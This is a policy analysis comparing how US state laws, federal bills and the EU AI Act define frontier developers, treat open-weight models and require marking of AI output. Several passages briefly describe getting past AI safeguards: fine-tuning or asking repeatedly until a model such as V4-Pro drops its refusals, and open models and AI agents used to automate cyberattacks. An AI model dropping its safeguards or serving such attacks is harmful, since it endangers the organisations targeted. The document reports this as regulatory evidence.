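New York initially set its threshold by spending on compute. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles. A spending test would cover a well-funded start-up even if it had no sales.

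Hochul signed the bill but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced the text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the new version adopts California's revenue test and cuts New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendment also removed the clause on distilled models, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, so New York's attempt to close the distillation gap will never take effect.

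The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, has the same two tests. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies annual independent audits as the main difference from the California and New York laws. The table draws on the text of all three laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
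|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must register | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Large developers need an independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an authority within 24 hours. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. New York also limits civil enforcement to large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An earlier version of the Illinois bill had the same limit and the same maximum penalties as New York.

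Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. Because the laws share definitions, developers only have to work out their status once. The shared definitions also leave the same gap in all three laws, since each puts a frontier developer without revenue in the lower tier.

### The federal bills

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would also vary developers' duties according to their size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model documentation, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among those duties. Franklin said the bill was aimed at only a handful of companies.

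Obernolte had already worked with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that June. Maldonado says the bipartisan House draft known as the Great American AI Act matches California's definition. If Congress adopted that definition, California's threshold, including its treatment of developers without revenue, would apply nationally.

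*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was still not law in early December.

### The case for regulating companies

Under SB 53, a technology company has no duties until it trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, however rich the company is. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing the threshold on the company instead. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they say a legislature could count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

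Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that companies change more slowly than models. In September 2024, shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A spending test would have covered OpenAI, whichever model it released next. It would also avoid many arguments about what counts as training compute, such as whether to include a failed run that the developer restarts from a checkpoint.

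Their other main argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model, so a rule that assesses models one at a time will miss them. A company might fail to protect a powerful training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also have a highly capable agent with little knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model with a lot, which might each be fairly safe alone but not together.

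Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law largely regulates banks as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines product by product because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory usually does not make that pill more dangerous.

The comparison with banks fits closed models much better than open-weight ones. A company that runs its model on its own servers can make it safer or more dangerous with each update, as a bank can with its products. Downloaded weights are more like a pill, because nothing the developer does later affects the copies, although users can retrain the weights. Rules for the company can still cover its testing, its security and its decision to publish the weights, but most of the ongoing supervision that Ball and Ramakrishnan value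 ends once the weights are released.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal also depends on frontier AI remaining expensive. They estimate that five to ten American firms make such systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Regulators could once identify these firms by the compute they used, but Caputo (2025) thinks compute is becoming a less reliable guide. That is a reason to stop using it for this purpose, as Ball and Ramakrishnan want. But if small teams can produce equally capable models cheaply, a threshold of $1 billion in spending will miss them too.

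A spending test is also harder to apply than a revenue test. A company with a $1.5 billion research budget would have to separate its work on broadly capable models from, say, its work on ranking advertisements. A regulator could audit that split, but accountants do not report it in a standard form. A legislature would also need an affiliates rule like California's to stop a corporate group from dividing its spending among subsidiaries.

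An article in Lawfare proposes a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. Critics of this model fear that the industry would capture such a body, or that its rules would stifle development. The article proposes to address both problems through the way the body is governed.

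Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the risks of the most advanced systems. They exclude everyday misuse, noting that identity fraud and child sexual abuse material are already illegal. Their argument therefore gives no reason to exempt small companies from marking AI-generated content. A company's spending affects how likely it is to build something unprecedented, but companies without billion-dollar laboratories can also produce convincing fake voices.

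### Counting users

Revenue is an unreliable measure of reach, because a company can earn a lot from a few clients or nothing from millions of people. A threshold based on users measures reach directly, and reach matters for some harms. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one system, a single flaw can affect them all at once, even if the underlying model could never help anyone build a weapon. A popular tool is also available to more people who want to misuse it.

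A user threshold is based on how many people use a tool, not on what share of them misuse it. Suppose one in 10,000 users of a photo app makes harmful fakes, and one in ten users of a face-swapping tool does. If the app has 1.5 million users and the tool has 20,000, then 150 people misuse the app and 2,000 misuse the tool, but a million-user threshold would cover only the app. These figures are invented, but the deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted show that people do build tools for making harmful fakes.

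The operator of an online service can count users from its own records, but the number depends on what it counts, since people may hold several accounts or share one. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The fashion retailer Zalando had 83 million, but argued that only about 30 million should count because the others had not seen listings from outside sellers. The EU's General Court rejected that argument in September 2025 because Zalando could not separate the two groups.

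Counting users gets harder when one company supplies the model and others supply the apps. If a developer sells model access to 50 apps with 100,000 users each, its model may reach five million people, but no app has a million users and the developer has only 50 customers. A law would have to specify whether the apps' users also count as the developer's.

No one can reliably count the users of a model that people run on their own computers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use them offline for years without the developer knowing. A hosting platform can count downloads, but the number of users can be far higher or lower. A company might download a file once and make it available to 10,000 employees. An automated testing system might download the same file every night without anyone ever using the model. People also copy weights to other sites, where the original host cannot count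 further downloads.

If a legislature required released models to report their use to the developer, anyone could avoid the reporting by running different software. Weights are only numbers, so the reporting would have to come from the software that runs them. People making illegal images would have the stronger reason to switch, but people who chose a local model for privacy would also have a good one.

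A user threshold unintentionally exempts most open-weight developers, unless they also run a popular website. California's marking law had this weakness when it used a one-million-user test.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold measures danger most directly. A regulator or developer gives the model tasks, such as finding flaws in software or planning a laboratory procedure, and the duty applies if the model does well enough. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and regularly update a definition based on capability. She argues that compute thresholds may subject models with identical capabilities to different rules.

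EU law already supplements its compute threshold with a test of this kind. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The provider must wait at least six months after the decision before asking the Commission to reconsider.

The criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act go well beyond test results. They include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute. The Commission must also consider what kinds of input and output the model handles, how it performs on benchmarks, how autonomously it works, how well it learns new tasks, which tools it can use, and its reach, measured by the number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business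 users in the EU have access to it.

The annex does not specify how much weight each criterion should have. This lets the Commission respond to a small but unusually capable model that a fixed threshold would miss, but it also makes the outcome hard for developers to predict. For this reason, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn want clear-cut rules even though they criticise compute thresholds. They think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. The reach criteria can also understate the use of open-weight models, because people who download weights do not register. Such a model could be in use across Europe and have hardly any registered users.

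### Having to test to learn whether one must test

If a law requires safety testing only for dangerous models, a developer must test its model to find out whether the law applies. A developer that does not test can truthfully say it knows of no dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this as a perverse incentive, because a company would gain by not investigating its models and not publishing its findings. They consider this especially harmful while the public depends on developers for most of its knowledge of these risks.

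Timing adds to the problem, because some precautions have to be in place during training, when a model's capabilities are hardest to determine.

The AI Act has a version of this circular problem. On a literal reading of Article 51, a model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models poses systemic risk whatever its training compute, and its provider must notify the Commission. The provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP could find out whether this applies only by comparing its model with the most advanced ones. In practice, the compute presumption handles the clear cases and the Commission can designate other models itself, which shifts much of the burden of identifying them from developers to the authorities.

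A law can avoid this circularity by using a simple measure that developers cannot avoid, such as compute or revenue, to decide who must evaluate their models, and then using the results to decide what else those developers must do. Heim recommends using compute this way, and SB 53 is broadly similar. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must define in its framework the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, assess its models against them and apply safeguards according to the results. The company chooses its own thresholds, but it can face a penalty for not following its framework. The law therefore requires capability testing, but the test results do not determine whether a developer is covered. However, a company can set its thresholds too high, and developers without $500 million in revenue do not have to set any.

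Even when a capability test is run honestly, its result depends on the test conditions. Suppose a model solves a difficult hacking task on 5% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and the user can tell when one has worked. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95^n, which is about 40% for ten attempts and more than 99% for a hundred. A capability threshold therefore has to specify how many attempts the tester makes, how long the model may reason and which tools it has. Otherwise, two careful testers could disagree about whether the same model meets the threshold.

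### When the result changes after release

A model's capabilities can also change after the test. Fine-tuning can stop it from refusing dangerous requests or teach it a specialised skill. Connecting it to a web browser, a code editor or other models can let it complete tasks that it could only describe before. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the capabilities of current systems come partly from such additions and from the computing power used to run them. Test results can therefore go out of date quickly. DeepSeek doubled V3's score on a mathematics competition by converting it into R1, which took about 5% more chip time.

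The developer of a closed model can repeat its tests when it adds a tool, and can withdraw the tool if the results are bad. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a frontier developer releases a substantially modified version of its model. After an open release, other people modify the model. The state laws do not clearly reach them, because California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power a person has used or intends to use. On the natural reading, someone who uses 10^20 FLOP to fine-tune a downloaded frontier model is not a frontier developer. The law also does not require the original developer to test every version that others make.

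A useful test of an open-weight model has to estimate what a skilled user could turn it into. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Such a test is more informative than questioning the model in its released form, but it cannot cover training methods and tools that people invent later, and by then the developer cannot recall the weights.

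### Four developers compared

The thresholds differ most in how they treat developers that are large in one respect and small in others. The table applies them to four imaginary cases. The large lab sells access to its own model and spends several billion dollars a year on research. The start-up has spent $400 million of its investors' money, half of it on compute, and only publishes weights. The efficient lab also only publishes weights, and its total research budget is $80 million. The app firm has built an image-generation app on another company's model and trained no general-purpose model of its own. The million-user test is hypothetical for all four.

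| | Large lab | Start-up | Efficient lab | App firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^24 | Negligible |
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | None | $40 million | $5 million |
| Users | 300 million | Unknown | Unknown | 1.5 million |
| Above 10^23 FLOP (EU, general-purpose) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Above 10^25 FLOP (EU, systemic risk presumed) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
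| EU designation below 10^25 FLOP | Not needed | Not needed | Possible | No, since it provides no model |
| Above 10^26 FLOP (three states, basic duties) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Also above $500 million revenue (three states, full duties) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Over $100 million spent on frontier compute (New York's original test) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Over $1 billion in AI research spending (Ball and Ramakrishnan's example) | Yes | No | No | No |
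| Over one million users | Yes | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Yes |

The start-up has the weakest oversight relative to what it has built. Under the state laws it must publish basic facts about its model and report critical safety incidents, but it faces no civil penalty if it does neither. The reporting duty has little effect because it begins when the developer discovers an incident, and the start-up cannot see what happens on other people's computers. Its model may be as capable as the large lab's, but the start-up, unlike the lab, cannot shut its model down. New York's original test would have put the two in the same tier.

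The efficient lab falls below every threshold in the table except the EU's lowest, which mainly requires documentation. That is the right result if its model is mediocre. But if better training methods have made the model as capable as the large lab's, only EU designation can impose further duties, and only after someone outside the lab has noticed and tested the model.

The app firm meets only the user test. That makes sense for a safety law, because the firm has not created any new dangerous capability. A marking duty based on user numbers would cover the firm, which can easily mark its pictures because they all pass through its servers. But the duty would stop applying if the firm fell from 1.5 million users to 500,000, even though each picture would be just as convincing.

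## Exemptions for openly released models

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duties depend on how it releases a model as well as on the model's size. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free licence is exempt from some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The American state safety laws have no such exemption.

### What the EU exemption removes

Article 53 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, sets out the paperwork duties for general-purpose models and the exemption from some of them. The technical documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model, and the authorities can request it. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

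Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and don't need to appoint a representative, but they must still meet the two copyright duties, which are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training data.

| Duty | Closed or restrictively licensed model, no systemic risk | Free and open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
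|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk evaluation, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

Recital 104 in the Act's preamble explains that the copyright duties remain because a model's weights do not necessarily reveal what its developer trained it on. EU law lets authors and publishers opt out of having their works mined for data, and the weights alone may not show whether a developer respected those opt-outs.

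The same recital explains that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk because letting outsiders inspect a dangerous model does not make it less dangerous, so an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse it. A developer can therefore lose the exemption without changing its licence if further training takes the model past 10^25 FLOP or the Commission designates it as having systemic risk. The exemption also does not affect the EU's marking duty.

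### The licence test

The European Commission explained how it interprets "free and open-source" in its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that wrongly claim the exemption up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

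The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer may verify who is downloading the model, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. It may also require users to credit it and to keep the same or comparable terms when they redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research, bans redistribution or requires a separate licence for certain commercial uses.

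As an exception, a licence may rule out uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria.

A developer also loses the exemption by charging for the model, even indirectly. This includes giving the model free to academics but billing companies, making users buy support before they can get the model, and offering it only on a site that charges or shows advertisements. Collecting users' personal data counts as payment unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. Optional extras, such as a premium version or a support contract, do not count as charging for the model as long as the free model works without them. Transactions between microenterprises do not count either.

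These conditions follow from the purpose of the exemption. The Act's preamble justifies it partly by the research and economic growth that freely shared models can bring, and a model that most companies are not allowed to use brings less of both. A developer that charges for its model also has income to pay for documentation.

The usage information the developer publishes must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs in order to build it into a product. The developer does not have to publish the training data or the training code.

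### Three licences under the test

DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which meets the exemption's licensing condition because it lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also sells access to R1 through an API, but this does not disqualify the model because the service is optional and people can download the weights for free. R1 took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so DeepSeek needs neither the technical documentation nor an EU representative. It must still provide a copyright policy and a training-data summary, but it has until August 2027 to do so because R1 came out before the duties began.

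Meta's Llama 3.1 Community Licence does not qualify for the exemption. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Under the guidelines, this kind of user limit disqualifies a licence, even though very few companies are that large. Meta must therefore document Llama 3.1 8B as fully as if it had kept the weights secret. The licence makes no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, because that model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

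Stable Diffusion 1's licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, is harder to classify. It permits commercial use and redistribution but bans a list of uses that includes exploiting minors, harassing people and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same bans. Stable Diffusion 1 is below the compute criterion for a general-purpose model, so it probably does not need the exemption, but a developer could use the same licence for a larger model. The ban on exploiting minors clearly fits the safety exception. The ban on medical advice is a doubtful fit because it covers harmless as well as dangerous advice, and the guidelines do not settle whether one disproportionate ban disqualifies an otherwise free licence. Although the law is meant to promote safety, a developer that wants certainty has a reason to drop its safety terms and use something like the MIT licence.

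### American laws and open weights

None of the three state safety laws, in California, New York and Illinois, exempts open-weight models. Instead, California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures its unreleased weights, a duty that stops mattering once the developer publishes them. Similarly, the final version of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required a developer to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not copies on other people's computers. This approach bases each duty on whether an open developer can perform it, which seems better than basing it on what the developer's licence permits.

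The lack of an exemption has had little effect so far, because the threshold in the state laws is 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventeenth of the threshold.

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed frontier models. The framework does not so far appear to cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

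### Whether openness replaces documentation

Supporters of exemptions argue that openness already provides transparency, that it broadens research and competition, that small developers cannot afford to comply, and that open models add little to the harm people can already do. These claims are independent and support different exemptions.

The AI Act's preamble relies on the claim about transparency, treating a model that meets the exemption's conditions as highly transparent. This view has some merit because outside researchers, auditors and journalists can examine a published model without its developer's permission, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The paper also cites a 2023 index in which developers of major open models tended to disclose more than developers of closed ones.

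But Kapoor and colleagues add that weights do not show where the training data came from or how people use the model afterwards. Even a good test score is hard to interpret without the training data, because the model may have seen the questions in training. The French open-source consultancy inno3 objects that the EU's definition guarantees neither access to training data nor that people can rebuild the model in practice, and so invites "open washing", with Meta's LLaMA as an example. The guidelines' licence test now excludes Llama 3.1, but the objection still applies to DeepSeek's R1, which has free weights but unpublished training data.

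The exemption removes two kinds of documentation, so defenders answer only part of the objection when they reply that the EU keeps the training-data summary for this reason. The first kind is information for companies that want to build on the model. They lose little, because they can read the published usage information and test the model themselves. The second is technical documentation for the authorities, who lose the developer's account of how it trained the model and the results of its tests. They cannot recover either by examining the weights. The claim about transparency therefore justifies dropping the information for other companies better than dropping the technical documentation.

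### Research, competition and cost

Open models have several benefits. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later on the same model, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire them. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models can be adapted for less widely spoken languages, and that they let other developers decide what a model may say. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses published weights in some of its safety research.

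Open models also compete on price. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that on hacking tasks both models solved every time, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the newest open models could do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. The competition has limits, since closed developers learn from their users' conversations and the AI chip market remains concentrated even when model weights are open.

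None of this shows that safety duties would stop the releases. Developers could still publish a model after documenting or testing it, and a company that spends millions of dollars on training will rarely give up a release to avoid some paperwork. The low price also helps everyone who uses the model, including attackers. The case for an exemption is stronger for developers with no commercial reason to publish, such as universities and volunteer groups, because even a modest burden might stop them from releasing a model. It is unknown how many releases the EU's documentation duties would deter.

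That reply depends on cost, and the EU exemption fits that justification badly because it depends on the licence, regardless of the developer's size. OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies, can claim it for its open-weight gpt-oss models, which have the permissive Apache licence, while a five-person start-up that allows only non-commercial use cannot. Small developers that qualify must still meet the copyright duties, which may be the harder ones for a team that collected its data from all over the web.

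Free release and an inability to pay for compliance often go together, because a small developer that charged for its model to cover those costs would lose the exemption. But a compute threshold addresses cost more directly, since it already leaves out developers who cannot pay for large training runs. Compliance costs are therefore a weak reason to exempt openly released models from duties that begin at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

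### Marginal risk

The claim that open models add little risk matters most for safety duties. In 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues outlined in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* how people might misuse such models for disinformation, targeted phishing and attacks on critical infrastructure. Kapoor and colleagues answered that all of these harms already existed, and that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with open models beyond what they could do without them.

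Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 phishing attacks succeed each year with existing tools, and that 1,050 would succeed if criminals also had a certain open model. Compared with existing tools, the model's marginal risk is 50 attacks a year. If offering the same model only through an API would have enabled 40 of those attacks, the marginal risk of releasing the weights is ten. The marginal risk can therefore depend heavily on which alternative the open model is compared with.

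The framework has six steps. The analyst first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then assesses the existing risk without open models and the existing defences against it, looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, and asks how easily new defences could counter that increase. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk.

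They then worked through two cases themselves. One was software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use the same ones first, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had automated the work with open models. They judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically.

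The other case was fake intimate imagery, where Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed, but people could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and others could then use those models without any skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was not feasible, though Kapoor and colleagues thought crackdowns on the fine-tuned versions could work. So even in 2024, the claim that open models add little risk was not true of every harm. It was weakest for synthetic images of real people, the harm most closely related to marking duties.

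With this method, if analysts compare each new model with the open models already available, every release may look harmless while the total harm grows. Ten releases that each increase a harm by 5% together increase it by 63%. A regulator can avoid this by fixing the baseline at a certain date, which the framework allows but does not require. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

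### The American recommendation to monitor

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA considered restricting open releases, monitoring them, or promoting openness. It advised against restrictions "at this time" and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, while keeping the option of restricting certain classes of weights later.

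NTIA's advice covered only the systems then available, so it was narrower than a general endorsement of open models. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency called it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits, even for someone who could predict perfectly what future models would do. It also conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after models with the dangerous capability had been released.

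That concession matters more for open models, since nobody can recall their weights after release. Monitoring can still give useful warning if closed models reach each dangerous capability first, because regulators then know what open models will soon be able to do. How much warning they get depends on how long open models take to catch up.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Several groups have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. They find the closed model that performed about as well as the best open model, then count the months between the two releases.

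Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score, put the average lag of open models behind closed ones at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Its page *Open-weight models* lists a separate October 2026 measurement of hacking and other cyber skills, which found a lag of six to seven months. AISI's cyber tests, published in July 2026, covered 70 narrow tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on the narrow tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

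| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cyber | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

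The lag is months rather than years in all of these figures, but they do not show a steady trend. AISI found that the cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's later cyber figure, which comes from different tests, is near the top of AISI's new range.

Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. AISI, by contrast, probably overstated the lag, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

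A lag of only months can also mean a large difference in ability when the frontier moves quickly. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber skill in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and would not predict whether open models would match them on the same schedule. CAISI fully assessed GLM-5.2 and found it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

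Still, a warning period of well under a year is short compared with the time a law can take to come into force. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. Powerful capabilities also don't stay confined to data centres for long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year.

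### Misuse of open models in 2026

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove the safeguards that its developer trained into it. AISI had little need to do this in its cyber tests of open models, because the models rarely refused. When V4-Pro did decline a task, asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that attackers had been using AI agents much more since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Compared with human attackers, the agents work faster, search more exhaustively and cost little to run at scale.

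This undermines the low estimate from 2024 for automated flaw-finding. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminals who had succeeded with open models, but the NCSC now says such models help make attacks cheap. Their estimate also assumed that defenders would keep up. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. A test that Epoch AI published in October 2026 shows one reason. GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

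However, the NCSC's warning does not show that open models have created a new kind of danger. The agency found nothing novel in the weaknesses that attackers exploited, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. It also named both open models and illegally resold access to models, but did not say how many attacks used each. If criminals can buy access to closed models, the marginal risk of open weights is smaller than the number of attacks suggests. Since 2024, the change has mainly been in the cost and speed of attacks that were already possible. That can still be a large marginal risk, because many organisations were safe only as long as nobody took the trouble to attack them.

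Defenders use open models too. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. An article in Lawfare describes open models as "extremely useful" for offensive cyber work, though Kimi K2.5 was still worse than its closed rivals at finding and exploiting flaws.

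On this evidence, blanket relief from safety duties is harder to defend for the most capable open models than it was in 2024. The EU's exemption excludes models with systemic risk, but the law presumes that risk based on training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 and that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model released in December 2025 under the MIT licence, took 4.2 × 10^24. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-4 scored 126 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146, more than twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The law presumes systemic risk at GPT-4's level of compute, yet the much more capable DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps its exemption unless the Commission designates it individually.

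## How far the marking duties in force reach

Under the EU AI Act, a free licence can exempt a developer from some paperwork, but not from the duty to mark AI-generated content. Now that California has dropped its user threshold, its marking law and the EU's can both apply to a one-person developer. The two laws differ on whether someone who publishes only weights has to do anything.

### What Article 50(2) requires

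Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Providers must therefore mark each output and ensure that people who come across it can check for the mark. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission takes the view that a provider who adds marks but offers no way to detect them has not complied.

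Providers must ensure that their marking methods are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A reliable method correctly identifies the system's output in normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after someone has compressed the file or tried to remove the mark. Interoperable methods work across different providers' tools.

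The paragraph does not mention revenue, users or training compute, so a company whose image app has 50 customers has the same duty as Google. Providers outside the EU also have the duty if they place a system on the EU market or if people in the EU use its output. The Commission would not apply the duty to a foreign provider merely because of incidental or unauthorised use in Europe.

The duty began on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. They do not have to mark anything their systems generated before August. But the duty applies regardless of when a system was released, so an open-source image program from 2023 that is still available seems to need to mark its output, even if its developers no longer work on it.

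Guidance came late for anyone without a legal department. The European Commission approved the text of the guidelines 13 days before the duty began. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The guidelines are also not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

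### Which content needs a mark

For a video with sound, the provider has to mark both the pictures and the sound. Text means characters that people are meant to read, and it excludes source code and very short outputs such as single words and image captions. A small company that turns an open-weight language model into a coding assistant may therefore have little to mark, while another company that uses the same model for a chatbot has to mark its answers. Text is also harder to mark than images or video. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) notes that standards for watermarking images and video have progressed, but that how to watermark text is far less clear.

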